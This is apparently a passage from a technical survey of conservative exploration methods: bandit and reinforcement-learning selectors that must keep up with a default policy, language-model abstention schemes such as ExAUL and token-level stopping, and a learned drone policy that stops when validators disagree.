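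The extra reward given up under this constraint has the form 1/(*αμ*₀) because the selector must save for tests before their results can show whether they were worth making. Suppose a new design is either 0.1 better or 0.1 worse per round than the default. As with the clinic's new drug, telling the two cases apart takes about 100 rounds and loses about 10 if the design is worse. Saving 10 takes 200 default rounds. If the design is better, each of those rounds gives up 0.1, or 20 in total. If the difference is 0.25 instead, the test takes about 16 rounds and loses about 4 if the design is worse. Saving 4 takes 80 default rounds, which again give up 20 in total if the design is better.

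Wu and colleagues prove that no algorithm can do much better. Any selector that keeps its expected total at or above (1 − *α*)*μ*₀*T*, whatever the alternatives are like, has a regret on some problem of at least order √(*KT*) or *K*/(*αμ*₀), whichever is larger. For four alternatives and 10,000 rounds, √(*KT*) is 200, and the other term changes as follows:

| *α* | Default's reward | *K*/(*αμ*₀) |
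|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.5 | 80 |
| 0.01 | 0.5 | 800 |
| 0.1 | 0.05 | 800 |
| 0.01 | 0.05 | 8,000 |

In the first row, caution adds little to the ordinary loss from learning, while in the last it could use up most of the run. Lattimore's formula *TK*/*B* gives the same figures when the permitted loss *B* is *αμ*₀*T*. Because *B* grows in proportion to the length of the run, the loss added by caution stays fixed.

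The lower bound uses only the total at the end of the run. In the worst case, therefore, requiring the selector's total to stay close to the default's in every round hurts performance hardly more than requiring it only at the end. On typical problems it hurts performance noticeably more, because a selector that can explore early has longer to use what it learns.

The constraint also reduces total reward less when the default is good. If the default is nearly as good as the best action and most alternatives are clearly worse, the selector soon discards those alternatives and loses little reward while it plays the default to build up a margin.

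If the default's reward is unknown, the selector can estimate it from the default rounds. The danger is underestimating it. If the estimate is 0.4 but the true reward is 0.5, the selector could settle on an action worth 0.36 and appear to meet a 90 percent requirement, though the true requirement is 0.45. Wu and colleagues therefore value the default at the upper end of its estimated range, and the alternatives at the lower end, when they calculate how much more reward the selector needs to meet the requirement. The regret is of the same order as when the default's reward is known.

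An adversarial environment is harder. If the default always earns exactly *μ*₀ and an adversary sets the other rewards between 0 and 1, a similar selector still meets the requirement, but the requirement adds a term to its regret bound that grows with 1/(*αμ*₀)². With four alternatives, *αμ*₀ = 0.05 and 99 percent confidence, the bound exceeds the number of rounds in any run shorter than 200 million rounds. Wu and colleagues leave open whether a better algorithm or a better proof could lower the bound.

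They tested the stochastic version on simulated problems with a default worth 0.5, one alternative worth 0.6 and three worth 0.4, averaging about 4,000 runs per setting. With *α* = 0.1, Conservative UCB eventually did nearly as well as ordinary UCB, and knowing the default's reward made only a small difference. BudgetFirst had to save a large budget before exploring. Unbalanced MOSS, one of Lattimore's algorithms, had low regret but broke the requirement in the early rounds.

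These simulations are needed because the theorem's constants are large. No selector could have a regret above 2,000 on this problem over 10,000 rounds, but the theorem's bound is about 6,500, even with the tighter of the paper's two ways of calculating the ranges. The problem is also mild, since even the worst alternative earns 80 percent of what the default does.

### Checking what the selector has actually earned

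Conservative UCB plays the default more often than is needed to meet the requirement. Suppose the rewards have a standard deviation of 1 and a new action's average is 0.6. With the settings used in the experiments, the action's lower limit stays at 0 for about the first 48 trials and passes 0.45 only after about 790. The selector has to play the default nearly 600 times to build up enough margin to test this action, even though the action is better than the default.

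Garcelon, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues (2020), in *Improved Algorithms for Conservative Exploration in Bandits*, simulated a selector that could check the requirement exactly. Its regret was almost the same as ordinary UCB's, so in their example nearly all of the extra regret caused by the requirement came from using pessimistic estimates to check it.

Their remedy is to start from the rewards the selector has received and subtract a single margin for luck. Suppose it has tried each of ten actions 100 times. The margin for the total of 100 results is a constant times √100 = 10, so ten separate margins add up to 100 times the constant. A single margin for all 1,000 results is only about 32 times the constant, because good and bad luck partly cancel across actions.

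Garcelon and colleagues also let the selector choose among all the actions that would keep the running total high enough, instead of falling back on the default whenever UCB's first choice is too risky. A less promising action may be safe and still provide useful information. They also consider a looser requirement that applies only at fixed checkpoints, such as a manager's review every few days. The selector can then explore between checkpoints and make up any loss before the next one. As the checkpoints become rarer, the regret bound approaches that of an unconstrained algorithm.

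*A One-Size-Fits-All Solution to Conservative Bandit Problems* (Du, Wang and Huang, 2021) removed the margin. Its method, GenCB, can turn any standard bandit algorithm into a conservative one. GenCB adds up the rewards received so far, assumes that the next exploratory round will earn 0, and explores only if the total would still meet the requirement.

With a default worth exactly 0.5 and *α* = 0.1, GenCB plays the default nine times and explores in round 10. If that round earns 0.6, the total is 5.1, which already exceeds the 4.95 required after round 11, so GenCB explores again in round 11. If round 11 earns nothing, it plays the default six times and explores again in round 18. Conservative UCB would have counted the 0.6 as zero and played the default nine more times after round 10 before exploring again.

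The requirement now holds with certainty for the actual total. Du and colleagues give the examples of a start-up with debts and a fund that has promised its clients a minimum return, neither of which can accept even a small probability of failure. The additional regret is a constant that doesn't grow with *T*, though it grows as *α* or the default's reward shrinks.

This certainty depends on the default giving a known reward every time, as a bank deposit does. Du and colleagues allow the reward to vary within a known range, as long as the bottom of the range is above zero. The clinic's protocol does not qualify because only its average reward is known.

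In the simulations, the default was worth 0.7 and the 24 to 144 alternatives were evenly spaced from 0.8 to 0.2, so about five in six were worse than the default. This is a harder test than the one with four alternatives. Over 50 runs, GenCB had lower regret than Conservative UCB. Its extra regret over ordinary UCB stopped growing after the early rounds, as the theory predicts.

### Defaults that treat each case differently

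A website can have one default design, but the clinic's protocol recommends different drugs for different patients. Kazerouni, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues (2016) extend the budget to defaults that vary like this in *Conservative Contextual Linear Bandits*. They describe each possible action for the current patient by a list of *d* numbers, which might combine the drug with the patient's age and blood pressure. The expected reward is a weighted sum of these numbers. The weights are unknown but the same for everyone, so one patient's result helps predict the results for others.

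Their algorithm, CLUCB, keeps a set of weights that fit the data. It finds the action that looks best under the most favourable weights in the set, then checks the requirement under the least favourable ones. It takes the action if the requirement still holds, and otherwise follows the protocol.

Kazerouni and colleagues prove that CLUCB plays the default only a limited number of times, however long the run. The uncertainty about the selector's total reward grows roughly with the square root of the number of exploratory rounds, while the permitted loss grows in proportion to that number. Suppose that after *m* exploratory rounds the uncertainty is 5√*m* and the permitted loss is 0.05*m*. The gap between them is largest at 2,500 rounds, when it is 250 − 125 = 125. Each default round adds 0.05 to the permitted loss, so closing the gap takes 125/0.05 = 2,500 default rounds. After 10,000 exploratory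 rounds, the permitted loss from those rounds alone covers the uncertainty. Halving *α* would raise the number of default rounds to 10,000, because the gap doubles and each default round adds half as much to the permitted loss.

The paper presents this fixed amount of extra regret as an improvement on Conservative UCB, whose extra regret grows with the logarithm of *T*. Du and colleagues object that the fixed amount depends on *δ*, the permitted probability of failure. If *δ* is set to 1/*T*, as is usual, this amount also grows with the logarithm of *T*.

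A second version, CLUCB2, doesn't need to be given the protocol's expected reward for each patient. It learns from both default and exploratory rounds, and its regret grows at the same rate as the first version's. But the designer still has to supply a positive lower bound on the protocol's expected reward. Past records may not be enough to predict the rewards of alternative actions, because they cover only the actions the protocol takes.

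In simulations with 100 actions and a default that was the tenth best, ordinary linear UCB broke the requirement in a substantial share of the first 1,000 rounds, especially when *α* was small, while CLUCB never broke it. *Stochastic Conservative Contextual Linear Bandits* (Lin, Lee and colleagues, 2022) adapts the method to cases where the selector has only a forecast of the situation, such as recommending seeds to a farmer when the best choice depends on next season's weather. It also assumes that the rewards of the farmer's usual choice are known.

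### When returning to the default isn't enough

In all these bandit problems, the default's average reward doesn't depend on what the selector did before. In reinforcement learning it can, because each action can change the state of the world, and the state affects later rewards.

Suppose a shop's usual ordering policy earns 0.5 a day, and the shop spends ten days testing a new policy that earns nothing. The new policy also empties the shelves, so the usual policy earns only 0.3 a day for the next 50 days while the stock recovers. If the shop is required to average 0.45 a day, the ten test days take 4.5 from its budget and the 50 recovery days take another 7.5. The shop must therefore save 12 before the test, which takes 240 days at 0.05 a day. The earlier calculation gives only 90 days because it leaves out the recovery period.

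*Conservative Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (Garcelon, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues, 2020) defines the requirement by comparing the expected reward of the sequence of policies the selector has used with what the default would have earned from the same starting state. The paper does not use actual rewards because even the best policy can be unlucky, so the selector cannot guarantee that its rewards will always keep up with the default's. It also does not average over every way the run might have gone, because the selector sees only one run and cannot estimate that average accurately.

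To estimate that reward, the selector has to allow for the time a policy takes to settle into its long-run average. Each policy also has a "span", which limits how much its starting state can raise or lower the total. In the paper's main experiment, the default averages 0.565 per step with a span of 0.651, so its expected total over 100 steps is between about 55.8 and 57.2. For a policy it has not fully explored, the selector must use pessimistic estimates of both the average and the span.

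At the start of each episode, the algorithm, CUCRL2, proposes an optimistic policy and calculates a lower bound on the expected total so far, minus an allowance for each change of policy. If the proposed policy could break the requirement during the episode, CUCRL2 uses the default instead.

The protection is weaker than in bandits in two ways. First, CUCRL2 may need the default for a number of steps of order √*T*, whereas CLUCB needs it for a limited number. CUCRL2 does still learn, since its total regret is of order √*T*, like that of the unconstrained algorithm it builds on. Second, the proof assumes that every policy keeps returning to every state, so the guarantee does not cover problems with irreversible mistakes, such as a bankruptcy. The bound also grows with the longest average time that any policy takes to get from one state to another. Garcelon and colleagues leave open whether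 the assumption is necessary.

The difficulty mostly disappears when every episode has a fixed length and starts in the same state. An entire episode then acts like one round of a bandit problem, and the number of episodes that use the default grows only with the logarithm of *T*. This model fits a simulated robot that starts each attempt from the same position, but not a shop whose stock carries over from day to day.

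The main experiment is an inventory problem with room for six items, run 100 times for 70,000 steps. CUCRL2 met the requirement for every *α* tested, while the unconstrained algorithm broke it in a significant share of the first 15,000 steps. This evidence is weaker than it looks because the default earned 94 percent of the best possible reward and the researchers had the selector re-evaluate its past policies at each episode. Re-evaluation improves the selector's estimates, but the regret proof does not cover it.

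### Bounded harm and known slack

A selector that never breaks the requirement depends on the two assumptions that Liaw and Plaut found in most earlier work:

- **Bounded harm:** there is a known limit on how much a single exploratory round can lose.
- **Known slack:** the default exceeds the required standard by a margin that the designer knows to be positive.

In the website example, the worst possible result in a round is 0, and the slack is 0.05 per round. The next table keeps that slack and varies the worst possible result.

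| Worst result of one exploratory round | Default rounds needed to pay for it |
|---|---|
| 0 | 9 |
| −1 | 29 |
| −100 | 2,009 |
| no limit | no number is enough |

Slack matters just as much. If the company raises its requirement from 90 to 99 percent of the default's revenue, the selector must play the default for 99 rounds to make up for one round that earns nothing. At 100 percent, playing the default builds up no surplus, so the selector can never try an action that might be worse. Du and colleagues also study investors who dislike variability. Switching between a fixed deposit and other investments itself makes returns more variable, so their method works for these investors only if the slack is large enough to cover this effect.

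Some recent papers impose stricter requirements but still rely on known slack. *Multi-Agent Stage-wise Conservative Linear Bandits* (2025) requires the expected reward in every single round to be at least 1 − *α* times the default's, so the selector cannot use earlier gains to offset later losses. It can still explore if actions can be adjusted gradually, as doses can. When rewards are linear and never negative, moving a tenth of the way from the default towards an untested action gives up at most a tenth of the default's reward. *Multi-Task Representation Learning for Conservative Linear Bandits* (2026) applies the same rule to several related problems at once. Both papers assume that the default's expected reward is known. The algorithm in *Safety in the Face of Adversity* (2025) never violates its constraints, which change slowly over time, but it needs a known safe starting point and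 some action that always satisfies the current constraint by a margin.

Other researchers have found ways to do without slack. *Reserve-Aware Contrast Certificates for Conservative Bandits with Uncertain Baselines* (2026) assumes only that the default's average reward is not negative, and lets the designer set aside a reserve. In the website example, a reserve of 4.5 would cover ten rounds that earn no reward at the start. The reserve is a loss the company agrees to accept, so the selector may fall below the original requirement by up to that amount.

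A second approach permits violations but limits their total. *Constrained Online Convex Optimization without Slater's Condition* (Yu, Lee and Lee, 2026) does not assume Slater's condition, which requires that some choice satisfy the constraint with room to spare. When the constraints are random draws, its algorithm has regret of order √*T* and an expected total violation of order √*T* ln *T*. Ignoring constants, that violation is about 920 over 10,000 rounds, or 0.09 per round, and about 0.014 per round over a million rounds. *Beyond Slater's Condition in Online CMDPs with Stochastic and Adversarial Constraints* (Stradi, Chiefari and colleagues, 2025) gets a similar result for reinforcement learning in episodes. It also bounds a stricter measure of violation, under which safe later episodes do not offset harmful early ones.

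Slack is also unnecessary when the default gives every option some chance of being chosen, as Müller and colleagues' default does. *Three Worlds for the Price of a Logarithm* (2026) keeps the expected loss relative to such a default to order ln *T*, with no percentage allowance.

These results mostly relax the assumption about slack. The assumption that harm is bounded is harder to relax, because a reserve or a limit on total violation works only if the selector can stop before the losses exceed it. If one round can do unlimited damage, the losses from the selector's first attempt may exceed any reserve.

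## Language models that may decline to answer

A language model that answers factual questions can reply "I don't know" instead of guessing. As in Chow's cheque reader, a program can give each answer a confidence score and withhold the answer if the score is too low. But the cut-off is harder to set, because a score of 0.8 need not mean an 80 percent chance of being right, and the same score can correspond to a different chance when the questions change.

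*Online Conformal Abstention Under Adversarial Bandit Feedback* (Lee, Jung and Park, 2025) describes a selector that learns its score threshold while the language model is in use. Its candidates are 1,000 evenly spaced thresholds from 0 to 1. For each question, the model writes an answer, which gets a score below 1. The selector draws a threshold at random, with probabilities that it learns, and shows the answer if the score is at least as high as the threshold. The user then marks the answer right or wrong. If the selector abstains, it receives no feedback on whether the hidden answer was right.

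The aim is to keep the selective risk, which is the share of errors among the answers shown, at or below a target *α*. Earlier methods, known as conformal abstention, assume that questions are independent draws from one population and that the correct answers are available. Lee and colleagues allow an adversary to choose each question after seeing all the selector's past decisions, but not the threshold the selector will draw next.

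### A target that any model can meet

If the target error rate is 10 percent, the selector can keep a running total, adding 0.9 for each wrong answer it shows and subtracting 0.1 for each right one. Abstaining leaves the total unchanged. This total, called the violation, is zero or less exactly when at most 10 percent of the answers shown were wrong. For example, after 100 answers with 15 errors, the violation is 13.5 − 8.5 = 5.

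A threshold of 1 hides every answer because every score is below 1. It is the fail-safe candidate because its violation is zero however poor the model is. Without it, the selector could miss the target however well it learned. Suppose the strictest of the other thresholds shows a fifth of the answers, and 30 percent of those are wrong. Even using that threshold would add 0.04 to the violation per question.

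This fail-safe has no slack, unlike the default in most conservative bandit problems, because only right answers reduce the violation. If the first answer shown is wrong, the selector already exceeds the target. Lee and colleagues therefore limit the total violation instead of ruling it out.

### The price of abstaining

Always abstaining would be a poor result for a model that knows many of the answers, so the loss also includes a charge for abstaining. It depends on a number *λ*, which sets how heavily violations count:

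| Outcome | Loss | With *α* = 0.1 and *λ* = 173 |
|---|---|---|
| Right answer | 0 | 0 |
| Abstention | (1 + *λα*)/(1 + *λ*) | 0.105 |
| Wrong answer | *λ*/(1 + *λ*) | 0.994 |

Lee and colleagues set *λ* to √*T*, which is about 173 for 30,000 questions. Showing an answer then has a lower expected loss than abstaining if the answer's chance of being wrong is below *α* + 1/*λ*, or about 0.106. This is Chow's rule with the loss for abstaining set just above the target *α*.

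Lee and colleagues state that the share of abstentions does not generally approach 100 percent, and the loss shows why. If a threshold shows a share *q* of the answers and a share *r* of those are wrong, its average loss is lower than that of always abstaining by

*q*(1 + *λ*(*α* − *r*))/(1 + *λ*).

This is positive whenever *r* is at or below the target. A threshold that shows 60 percent of the answers, with 5 percent of those wrong, is ahead by 0.033 per question, or about 1,000 over 30,000 questions. If exactly 10 percent of the shown answers are wrong, it is still ahead by about 100. Always abstaining is the best choice only if the error rate at every other threshold exceeds the target by more than 1/*λ*.

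### How thresholds share feedback

An ordinary bandit algorithm would learn about only one threshold per question, which is very slow with 1,000 thresholds. ExAUL, the algorithm of Lee and colleagues, uses the fact that many thresholds lead to the same decision. If it draws a threshold of 0.4 for an answer with a score of 0.7, and the user marks the answer wrong, it assigns the same loss to every threshold up to 0.7, because it would have shown the answer with any of them. If it draws 0.9 instead, it abstains and assigns the loss from abstaining to every threshold above 0.7.

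ExAUL then divides the loss by the total probability of the thresholds that share it, plus a small constant that keeps the estimates from becoming very large. If the thresholds up to 0.7 have a total probability of 0.8, the wrong answer counts as a loss of about 1.23 and lowers each of their weights by about 1.9 percent. An abstention would count as a loss of 0.51 for the thresholds above 0.7 and lower their weights by about 0.8 percent. As with CBA, a long run of abstentions therefore leads the selector to try the model again.

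The loss from abstaining is known in advance, so ExAUL could also update the thresholds above 0.7 after showing an answer. It doesn't do this, but sharing feedback within each group is enough to make its regret grow at the same rate as under full feedback. With *H* thresholds, its regret is, with probability at least 1 − *δ*, at most

4√(*T* ln *H*) + (1 + √(*T*/ln *H*)) ln(2/*δ*).

For 1,000 thresholds, 30,000 questions and 95 percent confidence, the bound is about 2,070. Without sharing, it is over 40,000, which is useless because no selector could lose more than 30,000.

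### What the guarantee says

The limit on the violation comes from comparing the selector with the threshold that always abstains. Let *A* be the number of answers shown and *V* the violation. Multiplied by 1 + *λ*, the selector's total loss is (*T* − *A*) + *λ*(*V* + *αT*), and that of always abstaining is *T* + *λαT*. The difference is *λV* − *A*. It cannot exceed (1 + *λ*) times the regret, so

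*V* ≤ (1 + 1/*λ*) · regret + *A*/*λ*.

With *λ* = √*T*, both terms grow no faster than √*T*, so the violation per question shrinks to zero. This argument does not depend on the quality of the model or its confidence score.

The constants are large, though. If ExAUL shows half of 30,000 answers, the violation may be as high as about 2,170, or 0.144 per answer shown. With a 10 percent target, the theorem therefore allows about 24 percent of the answers shown to be wrong. Over three million questions, with half the answers shown, the limit would be about 11.4 percent. If ExAUL shows only 1,000 of 30,000 answers, the theorem does not limit their error rate, because even 1,000 wrong answers would be within the permitted violation.

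The theorem also rules out needless abstention only after many questions. In the example above, the good threshold is ahead of always abstaining by about 1,000 after 30,000 questions. This is less than the permitted regret, so a selector that always abstained would still satisfy the bound. It would first break the bound after about 144,000 questions.

### Tests with GPT-5.4 and Llama 3.1

In a 2026 revision of the paper, Lee and colleagues tested ExAUL with GPT-5.4 and Llama 3.1 8B on two collections of factual questions, TriviaQA and Natural Questions (NQ). The confidence score measured how well an answer agreed with five other answers sampled from the same model. A smaller model, GPT-5.4-nano, provided the feedback. Its judgments matched human judgments on about 92 percent of roughly 4,300 answers.

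The table gives the percentage of errors among the answers shown for 30,000 NQ questions, with a target of 20 percent.

| Method | GPT-5.4 | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Answer everything | 28.2 | 44.8 |
| Bandit algorithm without shared feedback | 24.6 | 34.4 |
| ExAUL | 18.1 | 19.9 |
| Weighted vote with full feedback | 16.6 | 17.2 |

ExAUL met the target with both models, so it did much better than its worst-case bound. It also tolerated some incorrect feedback. When the researchers flipped up to 10 percent of the labels, it exceeded the target by at most 0.8 percentage points. When they flipped 20 percent, it exceeded the target by at most 2.9 points.

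In another test, GPT-5.4-mini chose questions intended to make the selector fail, based on the selector's past decisions. It began with difficult questions, which made ExAUL abstain more, then mixed in easy questions on which the answering model had low confidence. ExAUL still kept errors below the 20 percent target over 15,000 questions. However, the adversary had no information about the algorithm or the confidence score, so this test was easier than the worst case the theorem covers.

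The error rate can meet the target overall but exceed it for some types of question. With a 10 percent target and 60,000 questions, GPT-5.4's error rate was 7.0 percent when a fifth of the questions came from NQ, the harder collection, and 13.8 percent when four fifths did. Across these mixtures and both models, the error rate stayed at about 16 to 21 percent on NQ and 5 to 7 percent on TriviaQA. A user who asked only NQ-type questions would therefore see about twice the target error rate, even when the stream as a whole met the target.

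GPT-5.4 on NQ also shows what happens when no selective threshold works. About 44.5 percent of its answers had the highest possible score, and 14.8 percent of those were wrong. Any threshold below 1 lets all of those answers through, so for targets well below 14.8 percent, ExAUL moved towards always abstaining. The violation stayed under control, but the error rate among the few answers it showed was above the target. The fail-safe limits the total harm from those answers but cannot make them reliable, though a better confidence score might.

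### Stopping in the middle of an answer

ExAUL decides whether to abstain only after the model has finished its answer. A model may write thousands of tokens (words or parts of words) of reasoning before it answers a mathematics problem, and much of that computation is wasted if the answer is wrong. *Knowing When to Quit* (Davidov, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) lets the model abstain at any token.

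A finished answer earns 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. Abstaining earns a fixed reward *r* between 0 and 1, which represents the value of handing the problem to a person or a stronger model. At each token, the procedure estimates the probability that the finished answer will be right, given the text so far. It stops and abstains as soon as this probability falls below *r*.

Suppose stopping earns a reward of *r* = 0.3. A quarter of the model's attempts take a wrong turn that leaves a 10 percent chance of success, while the rest have a 70 percent chance. Finishing every attempt earns 0.55 on average. Stopping after a wrong turn earns 0.3 instead of 0.1 on a quarter of the attempts, which raises the average to 0.60. A procedure that had to decide before the model started would never abstain, because the overall chance of success is 55 percent, which is higher than *r*.

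If the probabilities are exact, the rule's average reward is at least as high as that of finishing every answer. It is also at least *r*, the reward for always abstaining, even if the model is poor. But the rule can stop too early because it ignores the option of stopping later. When *r* is 0.3 and the chance of success is 25 percent, the rule stops and gets 0.3. If the next step would reveal whether the chance is really 50 percent or zero, each equally likely, then waiting, and continuing only if it is 50 percent, would give 0.40 on average. Davidov and colleagues include this possible loss when they compare their rule with one that checks only once, at a fixed token.

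A higher *r* makes the model stop more often, so it completes only the more promising attempts. The paper states that a lower *r* gives more accurate answers, but its results show the opposite. In the experiments, the researchers chose an abstention rate and used a small set of separate problems to find the cut-off that would produce it. The actual rate was within about 1.2 percentage points of the target on average.

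To estimate the probability of success, they trained a small network on the model's internal activations, labeling each partial answer by whether the finished answer was right. The network adds little computation, but the protection depends on a learned estimate. If the network gives a 60 percent chance to attempts that succeed only 10 percent of the time, the model finishes them and earns less than *r*. The procedure doesn't update the network from feedback during use, so the network would keep making this mistake.

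The researchers tested the method on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and OlympiadBench, a set of competition problems. The table shows what percentage of the model's completed answers on OlympiadBench were correct.

| Method | Phi-3-mini | Qwen2.5-Math-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Answer everything | 16 | 43 |
| Abstain on 90 percent, best method with a single check | 34 | 75 |
| Abstain on 90 percent, check at every token | 64 | 91 |

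On GSM8K, where both models already answered nearly 90 percent of the problems correctly, the method reached 92 percent by abstaining on a tenth of them. It saved somewhat less computation than deciding before the answer began, but on average it stopped in the first half of the answer.

Whether a 90 percent abstention rate is sensible depends on the fallback. Out of 1,000 OlympiadBench problems, Phi-3-mini would get about 160 right if it answered all of them, but only 64 if it answered 100 and abstained on the rest. Abstaining at this rate is therefore worthwhile only if using the fallback on the other 900 is worth more than the 96 correct answers lost, or about 0.11 correct answers per problem.

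### When training never tries abstaining

Both procedures add abstention to the options from outside the model. Training the model to say "I don't know" on its own is harder, and Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues (2026) identify one reason in *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* They use reinforcement learning, rewarding a right answer with 1 and subtracting a fixed penalty for any answer. With a penalty of 0.60, a right answer earns 0.40, a wrong one −0.60 and an abstention 0, so answering is worthwhile only if the chance of being right is above 60 percent.

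The training method samples several responses to the same question and subtracts the average reward of the other responses from each response's reward. It makes responses with a positive difference more likely and those with a negative difference less likely. The next table shows these differences for four sampled responses.

| Sampled responses | Cost of 0.60 | Cost of 0.90 |
|---|---|---|
| One right, three wrong | right +1.00, wrong −0.33 | right +1.00, wrong −0.33 |
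| Four wrong | all 0 | all 0 |
| One right, two wrong, one abstention | right +0.80, wrong −0.53, abstention +0.27 | right +0.70, wrong −0.63, abstention +0.57 |

If all four responses are answers, the same penalty is subtracted from each reward, so it cancels when the rewards are compared. The model then gets the same training signal whether mistakes are minor or serious. If all four answers are wrong, the rewards provide no signal, although these are the questions on which the model most needs to learn to abstain. The penalty affects training only if at least one sampled response is an abstention, so the rewards don't directly encourage a model that never abstains to start. Comparing each reward with 0, the known reward for abstaining, would preserve the penalty's effect, but the study did not test this.

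Terven and colleagues trained Qwen3-14B in four ways, with three runs of each. The variants differed in how many responses they compared, whether each question came with one cost or several, and whether the reward used the stated cost or always 0.75. None consistently improved the model, and the differences between them changed direction from run to run. The researchers don't claim that the cancelled cost explains this. The original model already declined about a fifth of the TriviaQA questions when told the cost, so some groups of responses probably included abstentions.

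The researchers also trained a separate selector to judge the unchanged model's answers, and this worked better. The table averages the results for costs of 0.65 and 0.85. "Adjusted confidence" is the original model's own confidence, which the researchers converted into a probability using 500 TriviaQA questions.

| Method | TriviaQA: average reward | Answered | Errors among answers | NQ: average reward |
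|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model, told the cost | −0.141 | 79.4% | 42.9% | −0.279 |
| Best reinforcement-learning variant | +0.009 | 27.6% | 22.1% | −0.023 |
| Original model, adjusted confidence | +0.024 | 20.2% | 23.0% | −0.031 |
| Separate selector | +0.042 | 30.9% | 14.5% | −0.012 |
| Always abstain | 0 | 0% | none | 0 |

On TriviaQA, the separate selector answered more questions than the adjusted confidence score, with fewer errors. On NQ, every method did worse than always abstaining. The separate selector had learned only from TriviaQA and received no feedback on NQ, so it could not become more cautious as its errors mounted. ExAUL would eventually have moved towards the always-abstaining threshold, but probably not within this test's 500 questions.

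The study covers one model, short questions in English and only three runs per method. Its automatic grader marked an answer right only if it matched a reference answer, apart from minor differences in form. A review of 150 responses, not chosen at random, found 40 right answers that the grader had marked wrong. Correcting these grades hardly changed the separate selector's advantage on TriviaQA. On NQ, the selector's average reward rose to −0.004, too close to zero to tell whether it was better or worse than always abstaining.

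## Stopping a learned policy in the middle of a task

Stopping a language model halfway through an answer only wastes some computation, but a delivery drone stopped halfway through its route is still in the air and has to be landed. *Learning When to Stop* (Goel, Pei and Wang, 2026) studies when a learned policy should stop partway through a task like the drone's. Its algorithm, SeqRejectron, sets the stopping rule before deployment and doesn't adjust it afterwards.

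Suppose a company trains a drone's policy by imitation, so the policy learns to copy a human pilot. The company has logs from a calm training site that show the drone's state at each moment and how the pilot moved the controls. It now wants to use the drone in a windy city, where it has only tracking data from the same pilot's flights, which shows the drone's state but not the control movements. Goel and colleagues give the similar example of dashcam footage, which shows how expert drivers moved through a city but not how they steered.

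### Two requirements

Each step of a flight has a cost between 0 and 1, and the total for a flight is at most *C*. If a crash costs 1 and nothing else costs anything, *C* is 1. Goel and colleagues set two requirements:

- **Completeness:** under training conditions, the policy rarely stops before the end of the task.
- **Soundness:** under test conditions, the policy's expected cost before it stops is at most slightly higher than the expert's would be with the same stopping rule.

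A drone can satisfy soundness alone simply by never taking off, or completeness alone by never stopping. To satisfy both, it must tell familiar conditions from unfamiliar ones. The two requirements don't limit how often it stops in the city, and they include no penalty for stopping.

### How the validators work

SeqRejectron starts with a fixed list of possible policies and keeps those that reproduce every control movement in the logs. It arbitrarily picks one of these as the base policy, which flies the drone. The pilot's own policy must be on the list, but the company doesn't know which one it is. In calm air, all the remaining policies may act the same. In a gust, some may slow down while others turn into the wind, and the company can't tell from the logs which the pilot would do.

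Ideally, the drone would stop the first time the base policy differed from the pilot's. SeqRejectron approximates this with a small set of validators, which are other policies that fit the logs. The drone continues while every validator agrees with the base policy and stops at the first disagreement. Using every policy that fits the logs as a validator would be safer but could stop the drone far too often.

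A symmetry argument shows that a small set is enough. Suppose the company draws nine validators and one challenger independently from the same distribution over the remaining policies. On any recorded flight, the probability that the challenger disagrees with the base policy strictly before all nine validators is at most one in ten. The company doesn't know the right distribution to draw from, since the challenger that matters is the pilot's policy. But von Neumann's minimax theorem implies that some random way of choosing nine validators ensures that, whichever policy is the challenger, the validators are too late on at most a tenth of the recorded city flights on average.

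Goel and colleagues find such a distribution by simulating a repeated game. The challenger uses the Hedge algorithm to favour policies that earlier validators caught too late, and each new set of validators comes from the challenger's current distribution. Hedge is slow when the list of policies is long, so they also give a faster method, but it requires solving an unusual learning problem at each step.

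The full algorithm draws several sets of validators and combines them, because a single draw may be unlucky. With a target of 10 percent late stops and 95 percent confidence, it combines seven sets of 20.

### Why longer tasks don't need more data

SeqRejectron extends Rejectron, the single-decision algorithm from *Beyond Perturbations* (Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues, 2020). In each round, Rejectron looks for a classifier that matches the base classifier on the training examples but differs from it on many of the test examples, then rejects the test examples on which the two classifiers differ. *Theoretical Foundations of Adversarially Robust Learning* (2023) explains that each round rejects more than a fraction *ε* of the test examples, so there are fewer than 1/*ε* rounds.

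The company could run Rejectron separately at every step of a flight, but the errors would add up. To keep the same total error over a flight of 100 steps, the error rate per step would have to be 100 times lower. The data requirement grows with the inverse square of the error rate, so the company would need about 10,000 times as many flights.

SeqRejectron instead treats a whole flight as one example, with a yes-or-no result for whether the drone stopped before departing from what the pilot would have done. If it did, the drone and the pilot would have followed the same path up to that point and incurred the same costs. If it didn't, the extra cost is at most *C*, regardless of the number of steps.

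The drone rarely stops under training conditions for a similar reason. All the validators reproduce the logged control movements, so none of them would have stopped any logged flight. A rule that stops 5 percent of flights under these conditions would almost certainly have stopped at least one flight in a log of 1,000. The proof also allows for the number of rules that the algorithm could have chosen.

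The next table shows the theorem applied to a list of 1,000 policies, with the settings above and equal numbers of logged flights and tracked city flights.

| Flights of each kind | Stops under training conditions, at most | Extra cost in the city, at most |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 19.6% | 0.53 *C* |
| 100,000 | 2.0% | 0.17 *C* |
| 1,000,000 | 0.2% | 0.12 *C* |

These figures are the same for flights of 100 steps and 10,000 steps, provided *C* stays the same. If every step can cost 1, *C* grows with the length of the flight, so Goel and colleagues assume sparse costs, such as a single penalty for a crash.

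The list of policies must also be finite, and the amount of data required depends on the logarithm of its size. For 1,000 policies, the logarithm is about 6.9. If the company allows a separate choice among 1,000 rules at each of 100 steps, the logarithm rises to about 690, and the data requirement again grows with the length of the task. Using a single neural network at every step avoids this growth, but the list of its possible settings is huge. For a network with a million 16-bit parameters, the logarithm is about 11 million, and the theorem would require billions of flights.

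### Experts who vary, and experts the policy cannot copy

A pilot may not always do the same thing in the same situation. If the base policy turns left with probability 0.5 and a validator with probability 0.6, treating this difference as a disagreement would stop the drone almost immediately. For such stochastic policies, SeqRejectron measures the difference at each step by the squared Hellinger distance,

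1 − Σ √(*p*(*a*)*q*(*a*)),

where *p* and *q* are the two policies' probabilities for each action *a*. The distance is 0 for identical policies and 1 for policies that never choose the same action. The drone stops when the running total for any validator exceeds a threshold. In the example, each step adds about 0.005, so a threshold of 0.1 would stop the drone after 20 such steps. If one policy turned left with probability 0.9 and the other with probability 0.1, a single step would add 0.4 and stop it at once.

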